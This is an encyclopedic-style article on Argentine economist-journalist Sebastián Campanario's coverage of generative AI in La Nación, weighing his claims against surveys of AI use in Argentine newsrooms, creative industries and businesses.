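# Sebastián Campanario's coverage of generative AI in La Nación since ChatGPT

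## Campanario and his first reporting on ChatGPT

Sebastián Campanario is an Argentine economist and journalist who writes "Álter eco", a column on economics, innovation and technology in the Buenos Aires newspaper La Nación. He covers generative AI, which is software that learns from large collections of examples to produce text, images, sound or code on request. It reached a mass public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then Campanario had been writing about economics for many years, and he had probably already told a business audience that AI was about to end established ways of making money.

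### An economist in the newspapers

The fullest account of his training comes from an agency that books his talks. According to Experiencias' *Sebastián Campanario*, he has degrees in economics from the University of Buenos Aires and in journalism from TEA, a journalism school, and did graduate work at Columbia and Florida International universities. The agency also says he spent more than a decade at the daily Clarín, where he made his name with a column called "Economía insólita" ("unusual economics"). The agency has an interest in promoting him, and it is the only source here for his degrees and the column's name.

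La Nación's review *Ligero, pero no light* described Campanario as an economist who had moved successfully into journalism, first at Clarín and then at La Nación, where he wrote "Alter eco" in the Sunday economics supplement. The business daily El Cronista listed him, along with the biologist Diego Golombek and the mathematician Adrián Paenza, among the people honoured by Argentina's Konex awards for bringing specialist subjects to a general public. The agency dates his award to 2017.

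His books include *La economía de lo insólito*, *Ideas en la ducha* ("ideas in the shower") and *Modo esponja* ("sponge mode", his name for a habit of continuous learning). La Nación reviewed *Otra vuelta a la economía*, which he wrote with Martín Lousteau, a former economy minister. Consejo Salta's library record dates the book to 2012, ten years before ChatGPT. The two men asked which technological changes had been most useful to humanity and were willing to play down the internet boom. The publisher's blurb named the washing machine as a contender. It is hard to tell how much of this scepticism was Campanario's, since the reviewer found that the "double command" sometimes hid which author was speaking.

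The reviewer also saw a risk of flat assertions without enough explanation, but credited the authors with doubting their own ideas and citing people who disagreed with them. Both remarks are relevant to what Campanario later said about AI.

### The "meteorites" talk

At the fourth "Negocios del futuro" ("businesses of the future") event, Campanario said that quantum technology, blockchain (the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies), biotechnology and AI were "meteorites" about to wipe out traditional business models, which he called "dinosaurs". La Nación covered the event in *Las tecnologías del futuro ya existen, pero no están igualmente distribuidas*.

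The year of the talk is uncertain, but its content suggests that it predates ChatGPT. The summary lists AI as just one item, on a par with blockchain, and doesn't mention software that writes or draws.

Campanario based the argument on a line from the novelist William Gibson, that the future is already here but unevenly distributed. He said all four technologies were already happening, rather than five or ten years away, and the only open question was when they would spread. This is hard to test, because a firm that is still doing well can be described as one they haven't hit yet. In La Nación's short summary, he names no industry and gives no date by which he could be shown to be wrong.

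He was more careful about how the changes would combine. He said the future was getting harder to predict because the "exponential" trends had started to link up. He compared business models that joined AI to quantum technology and to the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection) to billiard shots off three, four or five cushions. This weakens his dinosaur comparison a little, because someone who can't foresee the combinations is not in a strong position to say which businesses they will finish off, or how soon.

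He also said that the speed of change was making many of the technology gurus' predictions obsolete. As an example, he said that people had talked some years earlier of AI destroying millions of jobs, but that there was now "a more positive discussion". His general point about predictions held up better than his reading of the mood, which soon became dated. In April 2023 La Nación (2023) opened its report of a discussion about AI by mentioning the many people who were wondering whether it would leave them without work.

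The rest of the talk, as reported, was about age. Campanario saw a countertrend towards giving people over 40 a fresh start, and thought business was losing a great deal by focusing on entrepreneurs under 35. The agency lists two books by him on life after 45 and after 50, which he may have begun before the talk.

### What arrived in November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. It ran on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. OpenAI had tuned the model with what Ozuna, in an article for the Mexican university Tec de Monterrey, calls supervised and reinforcement learning. In the supervised stage, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In the reinforcement stage, people rank the model's own answers, and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer.

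None of this gave the program a store of facts to check its answers against. The first version composed likely answers without looking anything up, so they could be false. *Chatgpt* (2023), an article in the Chilean magazine *Mensaje*, described the program's replies as based on information on the web, which is right about where much of the training text came from.

Much of what was new about ChatGPT was that anyone with a browser could type a question in ordinary language, get a fluent reply and carry on the conversation. Programs that wrote passable prose had existed for some years, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E had drawn much attention a few months before. Irais and Navarrete (2023) reported that by late January 2023 New York schools had banned ChatGPT, and that it had passed admissions tests and master's exams and fooled recruiters.

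According to Ozuna, ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly active users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. Mensaje gives the same number but counts registered people, a looser measure. Neither figure establishes adoption, meaning regular use by people or firms rather than availability, because both include people who tried the chatbot once out of curiosity. The evidence therefore only partly supports Campanario's claim about distribution. Access to this one technology did spread in weeks, which fits what he said about timing, but whether the dinosaurs were in trouble depends on what firms did with it.

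### The first year

A search found no pieces by Campanario from November 2022 to December 2023 on ChatGPT or GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023. He may well have written several, but his views in those months on exaggeration, errors and limits remain unknown and can't be inferred from the "meteorites" talk or his colleagues' articles.

The column's name doesn't help fill the gap, because a piece with "Álter eco" in its headline may not be by Campanario, and only the byline shows who wrote it. La Nación's author page *Alan Daitch* lists an "Álter eco" piece about who has the advantage in the new era of AI. Daitch is a technology entrepreneur who also writes for the paper.

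The Argentine press's coverage of AI that year is easier to establish. At the discussion that La Nación reported in April 2023, experts from several fields went through the advantages and drawbacks of AI point by point. Later that year, El Cronista called 2023 the year of artificial intelligence and described the false information that chatbots produce as its "worrying" reverse side. The technology companies admitted the problem, and the Cambridge Dictionary had added a new sense of "hallucinate" to cover it. El Cronista was particularly concerned about users still at school.

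## Creative work and the media

On 18 August 2024 La Nación published *Creatividad e inteligencia artificial*, a column about how people in advertising and music were using AI and whether a work made entirely with it would soon be a hit. The subject fits Campanario's interests, but no byline confirms that he wrote the column, so its arguments can be attributed only to an unidentified columnist and the people interviewed. A search found nothing under Campanario's name on writing, images, music, advertising or journalism.

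### The last mile, augmented imagination and the watermark

Two of the phrases in the headline, the "last mile" and the human "watermark", come from Diego Luque of the agency Pic Nic, who had started working with generative AI two years before ChatGPT's release. He borrowed "last mile" from delivery to describe the final stage of creative work. Luque said that AI had ended the anguish of the blank page by offering suggestions from the start, but that nothing could yet replace the human watermark in the last mile. By "watermark" he seems to have meant a trace of personal judgment in the finished piece.

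Martín Rabaglia's agency, Genosha, had AI play a client who criticised an idea before the real client saw it, and also used it for proofs of concept, artwork and production. This saved a great deal of time and money, but the "10-point" ideas still came from people. Rabaglia and Luque both thought people still did the most valuable part of the job, but Rabaglia thought that part was the idea, which usually comes early, while Luque thought it came at the end.

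Some later evidence fits Luque's version. Menghini (2026), in *La otra cara de la IA en la música*, reported on a Berklee College of Music study in which 32.5% of participants used AI for first ideas, melodies or reference tracks that they later reworked. It's unclear whether the AI drafts needed reworking or the musicians preferred to do it.

The phrase "augmented imagination" comes from Fernando Barbella, an Argentine at the agency Fraser in Munich. He said that someone with a talent for one art, such as writing, now had the tools to work in others, such as images. *El arte no está en la herramienta* (2026), an opinion piece in El Mostrador, argues that music generators won't automatically produce millions of great composers, just as millions of phone cameras haven't produced millions of great photographers. This only partly answers Barbella, who was talking about people who already had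 talent.

Barbella didn't expect AI to replace people in coming up with ideas, because it has no experience of life. He said that nobody had broken its heart and that it didn't know the fear of flying or a joke shared by three friends. He dated this opinion to August 2024 and added that it might be out of date within days or years.

His argument has lasted longer than that, and Suárez Jiménez (2026) made a similar one in *Lo que un prompt no puede darte*, accepting that AI can generate whole songs in seconds but objecting that a prompt (the typed request) contains no experience. Both writers may be right about this and still be wrong about what audiences will accept. A model trained on thousands of songs about heartbreak can imitate how people write about it, and a listener may not notice, or care, that the song didn't come from anyone's experience.

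The columnist found support for the watermark in new efforts to label work as made by humans, and in a study published in the *Journal of Hospitality Marketing & Management*. The study surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and found them less inclined to buy a product when its description included the term "AI". This is weak support for Luque, because the study measured what people said they would buy after reading a product description, and the column mentions no test with songs or pictures. Labels also differ from the watermark he described, since buyers who need a label to know that a person made something can't see the human trace in the work itself.

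### A number one made with AI

Campanario opened by asking what the first hit made completely with AI would be, and ended by asking whether one would top a film, book or music platform "this year or next", meaning by the end of 2025. He noted that people on the forecasting site Metaculus had been moving their predictions about AI to earlier dates, with events once expected in 2035 now expected closer to 2029. Rabaglia, who also plays bass in a rock band, was fascinated by Suno, an application that makes songs from a short request, and had no doubt that an AI song would soon be first on Spotify.

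He thought music made without human involvement was already very good. A month later, *Estrategias de la industria musical ante la IA* (2024), in the Chilean newspaper El Sur, described the results from Suno and its rival Udio as still somewhat simplistic. It cited a song the newspaper had requested about being a journalist in New York.

For music, the answer to the columnist's question is a qualified yes. In November 2025 the Guardian reported that "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated country song released under the name Breaking Rust, had topped Billboard's country downloads chart and Spotify's "Viral 50" list for the United States. Neither is a main chart: few people still pay for downloads, so a song can lead that chart with modest sales, and the viral list is based more on how fast songs are spreading than on how often they are played. A stronger case came just after the deadline, in January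 2026, when the BBC reported that a song by "Jacub", an AI creation, had topped Spotify's ranking in Sweden. The Swedish record industry's association kept the song out of the official chart because it was mainly AI-generated, while its makers said they had used AI as a tool. No similar case turned up for films or books.

The dispute over Jacub also shows that "100% AI" is hard to define, because someone still has to write the request, choose among the results and release the song. The same problem applies to the column's example of Barbella's campaign for a German tree-planting charity, "generated completely with AI", since Barbella was plainly involved in it.

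One hit is weak evidence of how much AI music people listen to. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) gives figures from the streaming service Deezer, which was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These made up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the low share partly reflects its own policy as well as listeners' tastes. But up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, so real people were probably listening even less than the share suggests.

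Contrary to Rabaglia, the Argentine songwriter Coti predicted that AI in music would last a very short time, in an interview in *Coti cuestiona la inteligencia artificial en la música* (Martínez López, September 2026). The number of uploads doesn't support this forecast. It would be more plausible if it were only about listeners, though Jacub's success in Sweden is evidence against that too.

### Cheap mistakes and who pays for them

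Campanario also watched artists and entertainers because the creative industries, or "passion economy" (*economía de la pasión*), tend to "run the film forward", showing other sectors what is coming. A mistake can kill a patient in health care or lose millions in finance, but people in entertainment and the arts can "get it wrong quickly and cheaply", so they are less afraid of risk and try new things first. Campanario's examples were new collaborative business models and payment in cryptocurrency, which video games and adult films were the first to adopt.

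Part of this argument is convincing. Genosha used AI mostly where a failure would stay inside the agency, and a bad criticism from a simulated client does almost no harm. The uploads to Deezer also fit, because someone who can make a song in seconds loses little by releasing hundreds that nobody plays.

Tolerance for error doesn't explain early adoption by itself. Adult sites had another reason to accept cryptocurrency, since banks and card companies often refuse to deal with them. Trading firms automated buying and selling long ago because the gains were large, even though their errors are expensive. Generative AI produces text, images and sound, which creative industries sell, so they would probably have been among the first to use it even if mistakes had mattered more.

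A bigger weakness is that the columnist considers only how a mistake harms the person who makes it and overlooks the harm to other people. Many streaming services divide a common pool of money according to plays, so undetected fake plays take income from other musicians.

Generative AI can harm artists even when it works as intended, as when an illustrator loses a commission to an image generator. Mutante's *Parasitar el arte* (2024), based on an interview with the Argentine artist Santiago Caruso and a manifesto by the group Arte Es Ética, describes how image generators learn from billions of pictures that companies gathered from the internet. Its first complaint is that the artists get no credit. No figure turned up for the income that Argentine artists have lost, so the size of the loss is unknown, but leaving it out understates the harm done by experiments with AI.

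Copyright was already a major dispute when the column appeared. *Usos del ChatGPT en la prensa escrita de Argentina* (Ibarreche, De Toma, Martínez Elebi et al., 2024) recounts that in December 2023 the New York Times sought "billions of dollars" from OpenAI and Microsoft for training ChatGPT on its articles. OpenAI replied that it could not have trained the program without copyrighted material. If courts make companies pay for that material, the firms that build and use these tools will bear part of the cost. The dispute was still unresolved in Argentina in July 2026, when Perfil's *El mal uso de la inteligencia artificial está matando al arte* (2026) called for a legal debate on generated music, manufactured books and simulated performances.

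### Argentine newsrooms

Many Argentine journalists took up ChatGPT quickly, even though a newspaper's mistakes are public and can lead to a lawsuit or a loss of trust. This makes journalism a hard case for the argument that people adopt generative AI where errors do little harm.

Ibarreche and colleagues at the University of Buenos Aires surveyed written-press journalists online between 25 September and 25 October 2024. Of the 107 respondents, some of whom worked at La Nación, Clarín and Infobae, 82.2% had used ChatGPT for work. Among those 88 users, 95.5% found it useful and 67% used it at least two days a week. About 55% of all respondents were therefore regular users, which is a better measure of adoption than the share who had ever used it for work.

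Even this is probably too high for the profession as a whole. The researchers say the sample isn't representative. They distributed the questionnaire through their own networks, their university and the press unions, almost 88% of the replies came from the city and province of Buenos Aires, and people interested in ChatGPT were more likely to answer. The Buenos Aires press union, SiPreBA, surveyed its own members that year and found that 23% used AI for work, up from 8.4% in 2023. The share rose to 47% in 2025, when more than a thousand people took part. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, but the gap is too wide to treat 82.2% as the national rate.

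The replies suggest that journalists didn't wait for AI to become safe more because it was free to try and their workloads were heavy than because its mistakes had minor consequences. Among users, 87.5% paid nothing for ChatGPT, and 54.5% had started out of curiosity, compared with 9.1% who had started because their employer decided it. Many were also short of time, since 55% of the sample worked for at least two outlets.

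Luque's idea of the last mile doesn't fully fit newsrooms either. The journalists often used ChatGPT for ideas, summaries and searches, which fits his view that the machine helps at the start. But writing articles and headlines was also among their most frequent uses, and Ibarreche and colleagues consider those tasks central to journalism.

A later, smaller survey suggests more cautious use of AI. The press unions and Fundación Heinrich Böll, a German political foundation, published it in April 2026 in *Apuntes para una regulación de la inteligencia artificial en los medios*. They surveyed 56 press workers, chosen deliberately rather than at random, between December 2025 and January 2026. The most common use was transcribing recordings, at 53.6%. Only 21.4% used AI to write short pieces automatically, and 5.4% used it for long ones. The argument about low-stakes errors is stronger for transcription,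 since a reporter can check a transcript against the recording before anyone else sees it.

One journalist in this survey had reversed the usual roles in the final check, using AI as an editor because the human editors were overwhelmed and let typos through. People may well be better at this check, but a newsroom still has to give them time to do it. About 70% of those surveyed said their employer had no clear internal policy on human supervision of AI content.

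The unions mainly object to what employers do with the time AI saves. Of the roughly 40 AI users in the survey, 40% said they were producing more than before, 27.5% that they were working harder, and 15% that they were working less. One respondent had gone from three or four articles to six or seven. Another said that Infobae had introduced a productivity table, mainly for its writers. The sample is small and the unions have a side in the dispute, but their report also includes results that don't help their case. Of the users, 43.6% thought the quality of their work had improved, the same share thought it hadn't changed, and only 12.8% thought it had got worse.

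Agustín Lecchi, SiPreBA's general secretary, adds that mass job losses are a threat and that readers have a right to know whether a person or a machine produced the news. Zuliana Lainez of the International Federation of Journalists, writing in the same report, describes a motion by Latin American unions that makes much the same complaint as the illustrators, accusing the big platforms of taking journalism without consent or adequate payment.

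The journalists who answered the university survey in 2024 were calmer about the future. Of them, 46.7% said generative AI didn't put the trade in danger, 18.7% said it did, and 29.9% were undecided. Their view is partly compatible with the more worried one, because a trade can survive while the people in it work harder for the same pay.

Lecchi also accuses media companies of hypocrisy for worrying publicly about AI while giving their staff little training or guidance. In August 2025 the publishers' association, ADEPA, published *La IA reconfigura el ecosistema informativo argentino*, which contains recommendations for companies and a guide to using AI in Argentine media. It doesn't seem to have reached many newsrooms by the end of that year, when 77.5% of respondents to the unions' survey said their employer had set no restrictions or recommendations. In the 2024 survey, the same share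 reported no policy on ChatGPT, and only one journalist knew of a style manual that covered it.

The unions are also behind on AI, and only two respondents knew of any union action in a workplace conflict over it. Lecchi's immediate aim is to add a section on AI to a new version of the law that protects professional journalists. The existing law dates from the 1940s, and Congress has extended it until 31 December. He says employers have ignored the unions' earlier proposals for regulating AI.

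## Companies, jobs and adoption in Argentina

On 1 July 2026 La Nación published a report by Lanzi (2026) on Campanario's view of how AI would advance in the coming years. Its headline, *Economía en forma de K*, refers to a new gap that AI is creating among companies. In a K-shaped economy some firms or workers pull ahead while others fall behind, like the two arms of the letter. The term became popular in 2020, when technology companies recovered quickly from the pandemic and restaurants and hotels didn't.

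Editors usually write headlines, so the phrase may not be Campanario's own. Neither the headline nor the subheading specifies which firms he expects to gain or lose, how the gap opens, or what he forecasts. No other account of his remarks turned up.

A K-shape requires more than uneven adoption. For AI to produce one, some firms have to use it more or better than others, this has to raise their sales or lower their costs, and the other firms have to stay behind. The last condition is hard to meet when the tools are cheap and competitors can copy each other. It's also hard to show that AI caused the gap, because well-run companies tend to adopt new technology first and might have pulled ahead without it. The Argentine evidence is mostly about the first condition, that firms differ in how they use AI.

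### Bubbles, solopreneurs and impatient investors

A limited search found no column by Campanario on AI in Argentine firms, or on jobs, an AI bubble, inequality or regulation, though he may have written about any of these. The pieces consulted do not address the dangers of advanced AI.

Another writer, Alan Daitch, covered some of these subjects in La Nación. The newspaper lists a piece by him on whether AI is a bubble or the foundation of a new revolution, and another on the "gold rush" for capital and talent. In his "Álter eco" piece, Daitch gives the advantage to generalists, the curious and "solopreneurs" (people who run a business alone). Its subject is close to that of the K-shaped economy, but it can't be used to fill in Campanario's argument because Daitch wrote it.

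In La Nación's unsigned August 2024 column on creativity, the columnist took a steep fall in technology shares as a sign that investors were getting impatient. The columnist also quoted Sebastián Cao, an Argentine engineer in a senior job at Tesla, who had said on a streaming programme that companies were quickly using AI to give consumers better tools, but that he had yet to see enough cases of business success.

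The fall in shares is poor evidence of impatience with AI, because weak American employment figures and a rise in Japanese interest rates also unsettled the markets that month. Cao's remark described mid-2024 reasonably well, but companies have since found many more uses for AI, above all in writing software, so the remark is no longer a good guide to what AI can do for a business.

### From use to adoption

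The figures that look most like a K come from a study of small and medium-sized firms by the consultancy Edelman for Microsoft. According to El Cronista's *Pymes argentinas ya destinan casi el 25% de su presupuesto IT*, 60% of these firms in Argentina were using some type of AI, as were 85% of "digital natives", firms that had worked digitally from the start. Since the 60% includes the digital natives, the share among the other firms must be below 60%, so the gap between the two groups must be more than 25 percentage points.

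This is a gap in use, and the digital natives may well have been growing faster before they had AI. "Some type of AI" is also so broad that it could cover both a shop whose owner occasionally asks a chatbot to write a social media post and a firm that has automated its billing. Microsoft sells AI to businesses and benefits if owners think their competitors already have it. The firms were spending an average of 24% of their technology budgets on AI, but this may be a small sum for a firm that buys little software.

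The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati is much less impressed by usage figures. In El Cronista's *Del piloto a la escala* he described adoption at work as bottom-up and "non-institutionalised individual experimentation". Only 16% of people reported an official AI strategy in their organisation, while 85.6% had taught themselves and 82.2% used free versions. He considered occasional or marginal use widespread, but warned against confusing it with efficient productive adoption, which he thought was still far off.

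His figures and Microsoft's can both be right, because employees can use AI at a firm that has no plan for it. The newspaper journalists surveyed in 2024 also fit his description.

Fredi Vivas, who runs the company Rocking Data, told El Cronista that most people in every Argentine company use AI, whether or not they admit it and whether or not the company chose the tool. "Every" is probably an exaggeration, and Vivas works in the AI business. But if he is even partly right, surveys of owners can miss employees who use AI without telling anyone, and can also count as adopters some firms where AI has changed very little.

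Levy Yeyati said that without executive sponsors, measurable goals and redesigned processes, AI initiatives are a corporate fashion that solves no concrete problem. This is a more plausible explanation of what separates winners from losers than access to a chatbot, which can't be the difference if most people have the same free one. A chatbot might save an accountant an hour a day, but the firm gains only if someone gives the accountant other useful work or clients value getting their accounts sooner. Otherwise the accountant has an easier day, which is a real benefit but won't show up in the firm's results.

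On this account, the upper arm of the K would be firms that reorganise work around AI, and the lower arm would be firms that leave its use to their staff. This is an inference from Levy Yeyati's remarks, and Campanario may have meant a different division. Jung and Katz also treat the problem as wider than access in *Impacto económico de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, a study for the United Nations' economic commission for the region. Their subtitle refers to both technological transformation and a lag in investment and workers' skills.

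Software that needs less human direction could change this. On the day of Lanzi's report, La Nación's *¿Puede un agente manejar un negocio entero?* (2026) covered a talk by the AI specialist Tomás García Piñeiro on whether agents, AI programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, could create and run businesses by themselves. He started from the premise that people still supervise AI, giving agents very specific goals within their work and letting them run. As long as this is true, firms need people who can set sensible goals and recognise bad results, and badly organised firms are likely to be short of them. If agents come to need less supervision, small firms could catch up by buying a capacity they could never afford to hire, or fall further behind if larger competitors buy more of it.

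### Evidence on productivity

The Argentine evidence is thinnest on the second condition for a K-shape, that AI makes the firms using it more productive. In October 2025 OpenAI published *Un primer acercamiento a la productividad impulsada por el ChatGPT*, which it called a first analysis of ChatGPT's impact in the country. The title already describes productivity as driven by ChatGPT, a conclusion in which OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest. The foreword is enthusiastic about Argentina's prospects because connectivity is high, the main operators have their 5G licences, and Spanish is so widely used that the product is easy to adapt. These are reasons to expect people to take up ChatGPT quickly, but they don't show that a firm produces more once its staff have done so.

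More independent work appeared in 2026, but it covered an unusual group of firms. *Startups x AI* (Stubrin, Asinsten and colleagues, 2026), a study for the innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank, examines adoption among start-ups in Latin America and the Caribbean. Start-ups are often founded by people comfortable with new technology, and they have few old procedures to replace. High adoption among them would be compatible with a K-shape, but would reveal little about the family firms and workshops that are supposed to be on the lower arm.

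A random sample of about 400 firms would improve on this, since it is enough to estimate the share using AI to within roughly five percentage points. Testing for a K is harder, because researchers would have to follow the same firms for several years, record their sales, costs and use of AI, and compare firms that were doing equally well at the start.

### Exposure and employment

*Impacto de la inteligencia artificial generativa en el empleo asalariado registrado* (Breard, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) was an early government study of generative AI and jobs. The team, from the labour ministry and the presidency's secretariat for strategic affairs, estimated exposure, meaning how far AI could affect the tasks that make up a job. They completed the study on 1 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release.

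Breard and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate the tasks, following a method from a recently published article. This makes it easier to cover thousands of tasks, but a model's assessment of its own abilities can be wrong, and a written description of a task omits much of what makes it difficult in practice. They called for research to validate the ratings empirically.

The study's estimate is now mainly of historical interest. AI can do many things in 2026 that GPT-4 couldn't do in 2023, so a job that looked safe then may be exposed today. The study also covers only registered private-sector employees. It leaves out public employees, the self-employed and people working off the books, who make up a large part of Argentina's workforce.

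Even a perfect measure of exposure wouldn't predict job losses. If AI lets a firm fill each order with 20% fewer hours of work, the firm needs 20% fewer staff if orders stay the same, but just as many if orders rise by 25%. In a K-shaped economy, a firm that uses AI heavily could therefore keep all its workers or hire more, while a competitor that hardly uses it loses customers and lays people off.

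Employment figures from 2024 can't easily show whether AI affected jobs, because Argentina was in recession for much of that year. Construction, for example, lost many jobs after the new government stopped most public works, and a chatbot can do very little of a builder's work. To find an effect of AI, researchers would have to compare occupations more and less exposed to it within the same industries, so that the recession affected both similarly.

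By 2026 the debate had turned to what Argentina should do about AI. Levy Yeyati discussed productivity, jobs and regulation with Daniel Yankelevich at the launch of the nadIA initiative. Canal-AR's *nadIA Summit* (2026) covered the discussion under a headline about why Argentina needs its own AI strategy. According to Levy Yeyati's figures, most Argentine workplaces had no AI strategy either.
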